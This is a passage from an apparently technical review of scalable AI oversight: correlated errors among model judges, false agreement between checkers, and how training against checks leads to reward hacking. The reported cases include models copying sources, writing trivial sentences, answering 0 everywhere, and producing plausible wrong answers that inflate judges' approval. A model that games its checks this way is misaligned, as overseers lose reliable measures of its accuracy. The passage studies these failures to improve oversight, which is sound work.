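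Reading off probabilities takes little compute, but it can be much less effective than having the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers. Comparing answers raised the AUROC on maths problems from 0.62 to 0.90 but made little difference on MMLU. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct did little better than guessing on most benchmarks.

### How often models make the same mistake

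Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to exclude that agreement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above the random rate is expected because some wrong options are more tempting than others, but an overseer needs to catch tempting errors too.

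These figures are compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found. Their figure is a share of all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy in a different way:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

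Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two models with the same accuracy as the real pair but unrelated errors. If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, by chance both would be right on 81% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on another 0.3%, for a chance agreement of 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, κ is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure, CAPA, uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of just their final choices.

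Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The overlap in mistakes increased with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains the trend. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but accuracy was still linked to greater overlap after they accounted for these factors.

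Shared mistakes also distort the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge will accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B.

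More recent models also make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of this, because good judges will all appear wrong on a mislabelled item.

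Adding more judges therefore helps less than their number suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes contain roughly as much independent information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on entailment, the task behind most faithfulness checks. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated judges could never raise that figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli deliberately included items on which people often disagree, so some of the "errors" are debatable.

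A majority vote can do worse than the best model taking part. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions about Colombian law correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted because models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

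Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of maths problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because that is only 17 problems. The models may also have given different wrong answers to some of them, and that disagreement would still have been a sign of error.

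### Calculating false agreement

False agreement occurs when two checkers both accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate its rate from three numbers. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

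The product p₁p₂ is the overlap one would expect by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. False agreement can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because both checkers have to make the mistake. In their example, one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The table shows how much the correlation matters:

| Correlation | False agreement | Better checker's errors exposed by disagreement |
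|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

In the last row, the less accurate checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts, so consulting it catches nothing new.

The formula also shows the tradeoff in using a weaker checker. On the main dataset that Hossain and colleagues used, six frontier models were wrong about 11% of the time, and the errors of models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Five small open models were wrong 34% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the frontier models. With these averages, two frontier judges from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a frontier judge and a small model on about 4.8%. The small model would therefore expose slightly more of the frontier judge's errors. But the pair would disagree on about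 35% of items instead of 11%, mostly because the small model was wrong, and someone would have to resolve those disagreements.

### Choosing a checker from another family

Operators often pick a checker from a different model family, hoping it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also took a verdict from the model's internal activations, using a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled claims to predict whether a claim is true.

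With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

According to the formula, the benefit is so small because correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on each checker's accuracy. A change of about one percentage point is also small compared with the differences between pairs, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

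The least correlated pair of checkers can have a higher false-agreement rate than a more correlated pair. Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, have a false-agreement rate of 4.2%. Two that each accept 20%, with a correlation of 0.1, have a rate of 5.6%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same effect in practice on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, where the least correlated pair had a false-agreement rate of 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair.

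Other studies also found that family makes little difference. On a mixture of benchmarks, Chen measured correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder one, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on questions requiring rough numerical estimates and found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs.

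Using probes to read the models' internal states didn't make their errors more independent either. When Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the verdicts so that the "Yes" answers and the probes accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of that improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers.

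### Certifying shared errors without labels

Calculating the error rates in the formula requires labels that show which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore adapted logical checks that others had used on single models. They paired each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one was true, and asked both models about each claim separately. For example, they paired the claim that 61 is smaller than 72 with the claim that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, the overseer can be certain that both have accepted a false claim, even without knowing which one is false.

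The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true and the false claim. The actual rate of false agreement can't be lower. In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them, so the rate of false agreement is 10%. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim, so the floor is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which an overseer without labels can't distinguish from a correct verdict.

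The hidden part can be large. Gorbett and colleagues calculated how often a claim that both models accepted was false, after correcting for the models' tendency to answer "Yes". For the median pair of models, the rate was 37% on the worst dataset, of which the floor certified 11 percentage points, and below 3% on short factual statements. Half of the claims in the test were false, because each pair of claims contained one true and one false claim. A smaller share of the accepted claims would be false in a system whose claims are mostly true. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning, which might have helped the models catch some of the errors.

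The floor approaches zero if training has made the models consistent. A perfectly consistent model accepts exactly one claim in each pair. When it is wrong, it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, so it never produces the contradiction that the floor counts. Two such models could share many errors and still have a floor of zero.

The probes showed this effect on BoolQ. When Gorbett and colleagues trained one type of probe on both claims in each pair, the floor certified only 5% of the false agreements. In 73% of all the false agreements, both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. When they trained the same type of probe on only one claim from each pair, the floor certified 20%. More questions of this kind wouldn't help, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair would leave every verdict the same. A floor near zero can therefore mean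 either that the models share few errors or that their shared errors are consistent.

The method also depends on pairing each claim with one that contradicts it. If both claims in a pair can be true, accepting both isn't an error. Writing the contradicting claim is easy for a comparison of two numbers but would be harder for a claim such as "this research plan is the most promising".

An overseer can still look for false claims among those that both models accept. One way is to rank the claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence and review the lowest-ranked first. This had an AUROC of 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the type of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. A detector that Gorbett and colleagues trained to find false agreements reached 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on datasets it hadn't seen. Using both models' activations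 was no better than using one model's. On the same claims, probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90, but they needed labelled claims from the same dataset.

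## What happens when a check becomes a training reward

A check that catches most of a model's errors can stop catching them once developers train the model to pass it. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, and a wrong answer that passes the check scores as well as a right one. Experiments in 2026 found this failure with rewards for supported sentences, agreement between samples, and a judge's approval. More careful rewards prevented much of the damage. But the most effective remedy for judges requires the judge to solve the problem itself, so it offers little protection on problems that no overseer can solve.

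### How training changes the errors

Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and a checker accepts 20 of them, for a false-positive rate of 20%. Developers then train the model against the checker, and the model learns to avoid 60 of the 80 errors that the checker caught but none of the 20 that it missed. The checker now accepts 20 of the remaining 40 errors, so its false-positive rate has risen to 50% although the checker itself is unchanged. The model still makes fewer errors than before. In a worse case, it replaces all 80 caught errors with errors of the kind that the checker misses, and so gets a perfect score while being wrong as often as before.

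The worse case is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If the model produces some errors by chance that the checker misses, training makes those errors more common, even if the model doesn't understand the checker or intend to fool it.

Most of the experiments below use a training algorithm called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each one a reward r, and the answer's advantage is

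A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

### Why copying raises a support score

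Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the most direct use of a faithfulness check in training. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported by the retrieved passages. The researchers called a sentence copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that appeared verbatim in the passages, and authored otherwise.

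The reward is an average over both kinds of sentence, and the checker accepts copied sentences more often. Replacing an authored sentence with a copied one therefore tends to raise the average, even if the model's own writing is no more accurate than before. If the checker accepts a share s_c of the copied sentences and s_a of the authored ones, and a share ρ of the sentences are copied, the reward is

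R = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it wrote itself. At those rates, copying half the sentences in an answer would raise its average score from 84.7% to 90.3%.

In a separate dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of authored ones, so it is reasonable for the checker to score copied sentences higher. But when those scores become a training reward, the model gets credit for the accuracy of its source.

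Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without two common safeguards. All figures except length are percentages:

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Trivial sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| With KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
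| With copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

As the reward approached its maximum, the answers contained less of what readers had asked for. Exact match, the share of the dataset's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer, fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. After training, 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. Since a support score doesn't penalize omissions, the model could also raise its reward by dropping any sentence that might fail the check.

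Copying is sometimes appropriate. A lawyer may prefer the exact words of a contract, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the plain reward works for applications where users want quotations. The loss of information is harder to defend, since few readers want 14-word answers to questions that need several sentences.

A KL penalty lowers the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from the original model's. With the penalty, copying stayed at about its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter. More sentences were also trivial, meaning that the checker would have accepted them given only the question. Pham and colleagues argue that a heavier penalty wouldn't help, because it would reduce both the gain in reward and the use of the shortcut.

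The copy penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the share of copied words, and is set just high enough that a copied sentence earns no more than one the model writes itself. Copying fell sharply, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. Since the support score was still 92.0%, the checker must have accepted most of these refusals, which copy nothing and contain almost nothing for it to reject.

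Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same reward without a penalty, hardly copied at all. Instead, it learned to write trivial sentences such as "A song was released" and "A film was made", which earned a reward of 99.8% with an exact match of 0.5%. Trivial claims also raised the score of the padded Eiffel Tower answer, but here they replaced the answer.

### Crediting only what the model writes

Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of the answer it appears in. A copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely, and a well-supported authored sentence in a low-scoring one becomes less likely. Pham and colleagues calculated which sentences GRPO would reinforce in samples from the untrained models. Of the sentences it would affect, GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of the non-trivial authored sentences that the passages supported, but also 72.0% of the copied sentences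 and 58.8% of the trivial ones.

Their alternative, authored-sentence credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

1. Less than half of it is copied.
2. The checker doesn't accept it from the question alone.
3. The checker accepts it from the passages.

The credit is 0 when the checker's probability p is 0.5 or lower, and otherwise

credit = 1 − ln p / ln 0.5

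A probability of 0.75 gives a credit of 0.58, and a probability of 1 gives a credit of 1. The program then compares each sentence's credit with the credits of every sentence in all the sampled answers to that question. A sentence that fails any test gets the lowest possible credit, so its advantage is never positive. In one example, an answer contained a copied sentence, a trivial sentence, and a supported sentence that the model wrote itself. GRPO gave all three an advantage of +0.5, whereas the new method gave the third sentence +1.0 and the other two −1.0.

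Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five datasets, three of which were not used in training. In all 20 combinations, the models made fewer errors in their authored sentences and wrote more supported ones, without copying or refusing more. The median drop in the error rate was 38%, as measured by a judge that came from a different model family and had no role in training. The median number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by 46%. Human annotators also found fewer errors in a smaller sample from Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of authored sentences that were unsupported fell from 33.2% before training to 24.8% after.

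Choosing the method with the higher training reward would have meant choosing the wrong one. Averaged over the 20 combinations, the support reward with a KL penalty reached 92.7%, and authored-sentence credit reached 90.6%. But two AI judges who compared whole answers preferred the original model's answers to those from the KL method, and rated the answers from authored-sentence credit about as good as the original model's.

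The three tests block shortcuts that the researchers already knew about. The copying test compares words, so a close paraphrase of the source passes. After training with the method, models wrote fewer close paraphrases in 17 of the 20 combinations, but training lasted only one pass through about 3,700 questions, and models trained for longer might still learn to write them. The trained models also refused less often when the passages didn't contain an answer, and in those cases the judge preferred the original model's refusals. Most importantly, two of the three tests rely on the checker, so if it accepts an unsupported sentence, training will still reinforce the error.

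### Rewarding agreement

Developers can also train a model without any source by using consistency sampling as the reward. For each problem, the model gives several answers, the training program takes the most common one as the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tried this with Qwen and Llama models. Only a Qwen model with extra mathematical training kept improving. On science problems, Qwen2.5-3B improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 training steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same after deriving the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. All its samples agreed on 0, so each answer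 earned the full reward, and the semantic entropy would have been zero.

In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had warned that a model could earn this reward by answering every maths problem with 0. They proposed rewarding the consistency of the reasoning steps instead.

A mathematical argument explains why voting can make a model worse. Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RL*, consider one problem in isolation and group all wrong answers together. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and votes with three samples, the right answer wins the vote with probability

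3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35%

The label is therefore wrong 65% of the time, and training makes the right answer even rarer. In this simplified setting, training on the vote pushes any answer that starts above 50% towards 100% and any answer that starts below 50% towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct.

Yang and colleagues instead have two different models label each other's answers. They prove that both models converge on the right answer whenever p_A + p_B is greater than 1, where p_A and p_B are the models' starting probabilities of being right. A model that starts at 20% would fall to zero if it voted alone, but it can converge on the right answer with a partner that starts at 90%.

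By the same theorem, if the two models start at 70% and 20%, both converge on the wrong answer because the sum is below 100%. The better model would have reached the right answer alone. Exchanging labels makes it more likely that both models end up right, but also that both end up wrong. It helps overall only if the models are usually right and make different mistakes, which cross-model checking also needs.

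Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were each about 22 percentage points more accurate on a set of competition maths problems after training on each other's labels than after training on their own votes. Most of that difference arose because the models trained on their own votes collapsed late in training.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Voting often works better than the argument about a single problem suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains this by looking at the whole batch. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems, perhaps 256, and applies them to one set of parameters. Wilson et al. estimate that at typical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to that problem. A wrong label therefore matters only if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong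 labels.

If the errors in the labels are unrelated to each other, they mostly cancel out. Making a batch four times as large gives about four times as much useful signal, because correct labels push the model in the same direction, but only about twice as much error. Errors that also push in a shared direction grow as fast as the signal, so increasing the batch size doesn't remove them.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by calculating the training update for different rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B. They compared the direction of each update with the one that correct labels would give. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means that the update points away from it:

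| Reward | Answers with a wrong reward | Similarity in direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels with random errors | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels with errors that depend on answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same, with more errors | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Vote weighted by the model's confidence | 23.3% | 0.98 |

The estimates correct for sampling noise, which is why one slightly exceeds 1. Random errors in a fifth of the rewards left the direction unchanged, but the same share of errors tied to length nearly destroyed it. A check's error rate is therefore of little use in judging whether the check is safe as a reward unless we also know whether the errors have something in common.

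This also explains how training on majority votes can correct answers that the vote gets wrong. Wilson and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-4B on majority votes for 20 steps. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. Afterwards, the majority was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling without further training would have produced. The model hadn't trained on those problems, so the improvement came from what it had learned on others.

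Voting still improved the model less than correct labels did over a whole training run. On the full set of 500 problems, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with correct labels. Small errors also accumulated across steps slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The experiment covered only 20 steps, whereas the model in Rahman and colleagues' experiment collapsed after 500. Answering 0 to everything is an extreme case of a shared error, because every problem then pushes the model in the same direction.

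An overseer without labels can't easily tell which situation a model is in. Wilson and colleagues needed the correct answers to measure whether the errors were related. They expect voting to fail where misconceptions are widespread.

### Letting votes propose and proofs decide

In mathematics, a proof checker can determine the reward instead of a majority vote. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the model answers each problem eight times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. A separate system translates the problem and the candidate into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the answers that match the candidate earn a reward of 1. Checking only one candidate per problem limits the computation required.

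A failed search doesn't mean the candidate is wrong, since the translation or the search may have been at fault. Giving every answer a reward of zero would be safe, but the model would learn nothing from that problem. JURY-RL instead compares the remaining answers with one another. Suppose five of the eight answers are 12, two are 15 and one is 20, and the system can't prove 12. Each 15 then receives about +0.11, the 20 receives −0.20, and each 12 receives almost zero. This avoids rewarding an unproved majority, but it rewards the runner-up, which is also unproved.

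Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 maths problems and averaged their scores over nine benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |
| JURY-RL | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, or nothing if none is found | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, or majority vote if none is found | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |

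JURY-RL roughly matched training on correct answers, without using any. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. But if the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the system proves it, the reward is the same as plain majority voting, and the two rows should match. Either the runs differed in some other way or results vary a great deal between runs. If results vary that much, the smaller gaps in the table are also hard to interpret.

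Proofs didn't remove false positives. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean system accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% of those an AI judge accepted. Lean itself doesn't accept false theorems, so the remaining 15.5% must come mainly from translation errors, where the theorem Lean checked didn't match the original problem. A model under training could in principle learn to exploit these errors, although it has fewer chances to do so than with a judge.

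### Training against a judge's approval

Answers to most tasks can't be formally proved correct, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested how training on such judgments affects accuracy. Qwen3-4B answered school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. To measure accuracy, a program compared the final answers with the official ones.

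After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while the model's accuracy had stayed near 0.20. The share of wrong answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 91%. The new errors tended to be shorter, clearly laid out solutions with wrong arithmetic rather than obvious tricks. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, with the same data and algorithm, accuracy rose by about 0.03 and the judge's scores didn't inflate, so the judge's reward caused the problem.

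The experiment used small models on school mathematics. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and telling it to return only an answer and a brief trace. This makes the headline gap much larger than it would be in normal use. Zhou justifies this by saying the setting imitates a model working at the edge of its ability.

A simple calculation shows why low accuracy matters so much. The judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so

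pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

If 20% of the answers are right, the gap can't exceed 80 points, and if 90% are right, it can't exceed 10. The bound is just arithmetic and would hold for any judge. What the experiments add is how close training brought the judge to it:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
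| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

With normal reasoning, the gap was under a tenth. But an overseer who can't tell how accurate the model is wouldn't know which row applied.

The effect also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's scores inflated in three of five runs.

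### Adding more judges

Judges from other families accepted many of the same errors, although the model had never trained against those judges. The false-positive rate of a Llama judge rose from 48% to 57%, and that of a Gemma judge from 76% to 92%. A panel that required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to all accept an answer was also less reliable after training. It accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training, compared with 55% afterwards in the most favourable run and 65% on average over three runs.

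The three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors had been independent. Most of the failure therefore comes from each judge's high false-positive rate, and only a small part from correlation between their errors. This matches the earlier finding that a checker's accuracy matters at least as much as its family.

When the whole panel was used as the training reward, the share of the model's wrong answers that it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had played no part in training went from accepting 56% to accepting 85%. Zhou argues that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If training makes wrong answers look more plausible to all of them, no voting rule can fix the problem, because any rule must accept an answer that every judge accepts.

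### Making the judge answer first

The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of these problems when it had room to work and couldn't see the model's answer. But when it was told to solve the problem before scoring a visible answer, its false-positive rate was still 71.9%. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the model's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the model's answer was still visible. This test used a subset of 128 problems, so the judge accepted only about one wrong answer. Hiding the model's answer gave a similar rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

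When the version with the hidden answer was used as a training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three training runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the model's accuracy hardly changed, so the model didn't learn much from it.

Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge to it. In the Gemma experiment, however, some of the improvement from having the judge solve the problems itself may have come from the extra room to work through them. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems had its reasoning mode on and could write 2,048. A fair test would give both judges the same limit.

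The method comes with a guarantee. A judge that works independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

false-positive rate ≤ 1 − the judge's own accuracy

For a judge that is right 93% of the time, the limit is 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to a maths problem rarely agree by chance. The limit also helps to check whether a judge worked independently. The judge that Zhou had told to solve the problem first had a rate of 71.9%, so the model's answer must have influenced its verdicts.

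### When the judge can't solve the problem

The guarantee weakens when the judge can't solve many of the problems, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant to handle. If the judge can solve only half of the problems, up to half of the wrong answers could pass, and if it can solve only 10%, up to 90% could. The judge also rejects any correct answer that it can't reach itself, so on problems it can never solve, it would reject every correct answer, and any answer it accepted would be an error it shared with the model.

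Zhou's programming experiment shows the limit in practice. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it liked best. No training took place, but selection has a similar effect, because it favours programs that the judge wrongly accepts. With Qwen3-1.7B as its own judge, the gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 0.20 with one program to 0.59 with 16. The table shows what happened to the gap when the judge had to commit to its own solution first:

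| Judge | Ordinary judging | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 0.23 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing first helped the 8B judge, but that judge is nearly five times as large as the model that wrote the programs. In scalable oversight, the judge is instead weaker than the model it judges.

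Rewarding a model for matching the judge's answers could also train it to reproduce the judge's mistakes. This may do little harm if the judge is right 93% of the time. With a weak judge, though, the model could learn to give the answer the judge would have given, even when it could have found a better one. Zhou notes that the guarantee becomes looser if the judge's and the model's errors are strongly correlated, but the experiments didn't test a long training run with a judge that was usually wrong.

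The remedy also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, and a long report has no single answer to match. In a RAG system, a judge could answer a short factual question from the passages before reading the model's answer, but only if it has access to them.

Some checks don't require the judge to solve the problem. JURY-RL's reward, for example, depends on an accurate translation and a successful proof search. For open-ended work, Zhou suggests that future judges could commit to a scoring rubric or a set of executable tests before reading the output. Writing good tests can be easier than writing the program, but an overseer who doesn't understand the task may not know what to test for.

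## People reviewing with retrieved evidence

When no automatic judge is good enough, a person may have to decide whether to accept an AI's output. The checks described so far produce material that could help that person, such as quotations, search results, verdicts and confidence scores. In one experiment, people who were less accurate than the AI still improved the overall result by deciding the cases where it was unsure, and quotations without a verdict helped them most. Later experiments on other tasks found much smaller gains or none, and in some, people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes after seeing its answers.

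### Sending uncertain cases to people

Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the 1,918 Gemini sentences correctly. The people they recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote). Based on these figures alone, an overseer might leave people out.

But the AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. Of its 50 attempts at each sentence, an average of about 33 were in the required format. Its confidence was the share of these that gave the most common verdict, so if 20 out of 33 called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or lower. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, and the people's majority vote was correct on 71.3%.

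If people take over a share s of the cases, and on those cases they are right with frequency h and the AI with frequency a, then overall accuracy changes by

gain = s(h − a)

Here people received 14.6% of the cases (s) and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them (h − a), which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. People can therefore raise accuracy without being better than the AI overall, provided they are better on the cases they receive.

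The arrangement does not catch the AI's confident mistakes. The accuracy figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences above the threshold, which no person reviewed.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The team then tested what to show the people who rated the uncertain sentences. One group worked without help, and nine other groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. Each group had about 72 people. In a sample display about strawberries and vitamin C, the AI quotes one page saying that adults need 40 mg a day and another saying that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 mg. Below its summary of this evidence, it gives the verdict "Accurate" and a confidence of 95%. A rater who sees only the search results and quotations has to compare the two numbers and reach a verdict.

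The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences:

| Help | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% follows from the other figures, because the AI was right about 60.5% of these sentences and 0.605 × 86 + 0.395 × 45 ≈ 69.8.

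Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as people doing worse with help than without it on cases that the AI gets wrong. The AI's reasoning and verdicts caused a lot of it. Raters' accuracy rose by about 15 points where the AI was right and fell by about 16 where it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

Raters still over-relied on the output when it came with a confidence score, even though all the scores for these sentences were low. This happened whether they saw the full output or only a verdict with the score. Raters who saw a verdict alone were also less accurate where it was wrong, but that difference could be due to chance.

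Quotations are less misleading than explanations because, if the AI finds the right page but misreads it, a rater who sees only the page may still read it correctly. An explanation is an argument for the AI's verdict, so when the verdict is wrong, the rater is given reasons to believe it anyway. The AI's selection of quotations also seems to have mattered, since raters who saw only the search results did about as well as those without help.

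Jain and colleagues showed one group of raters two AI outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. This avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy. The researchers suspect that the raters ignored the arguments because there was so much text. Carro and colleagues' human judges, however, did better after reading a debate.

The evidence for over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The improvement from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine kinds of help with the same baseline. If none of them had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be about one in five. The over-reliance on the full output had a p-value below 0.001.

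### Practice removed the benefit

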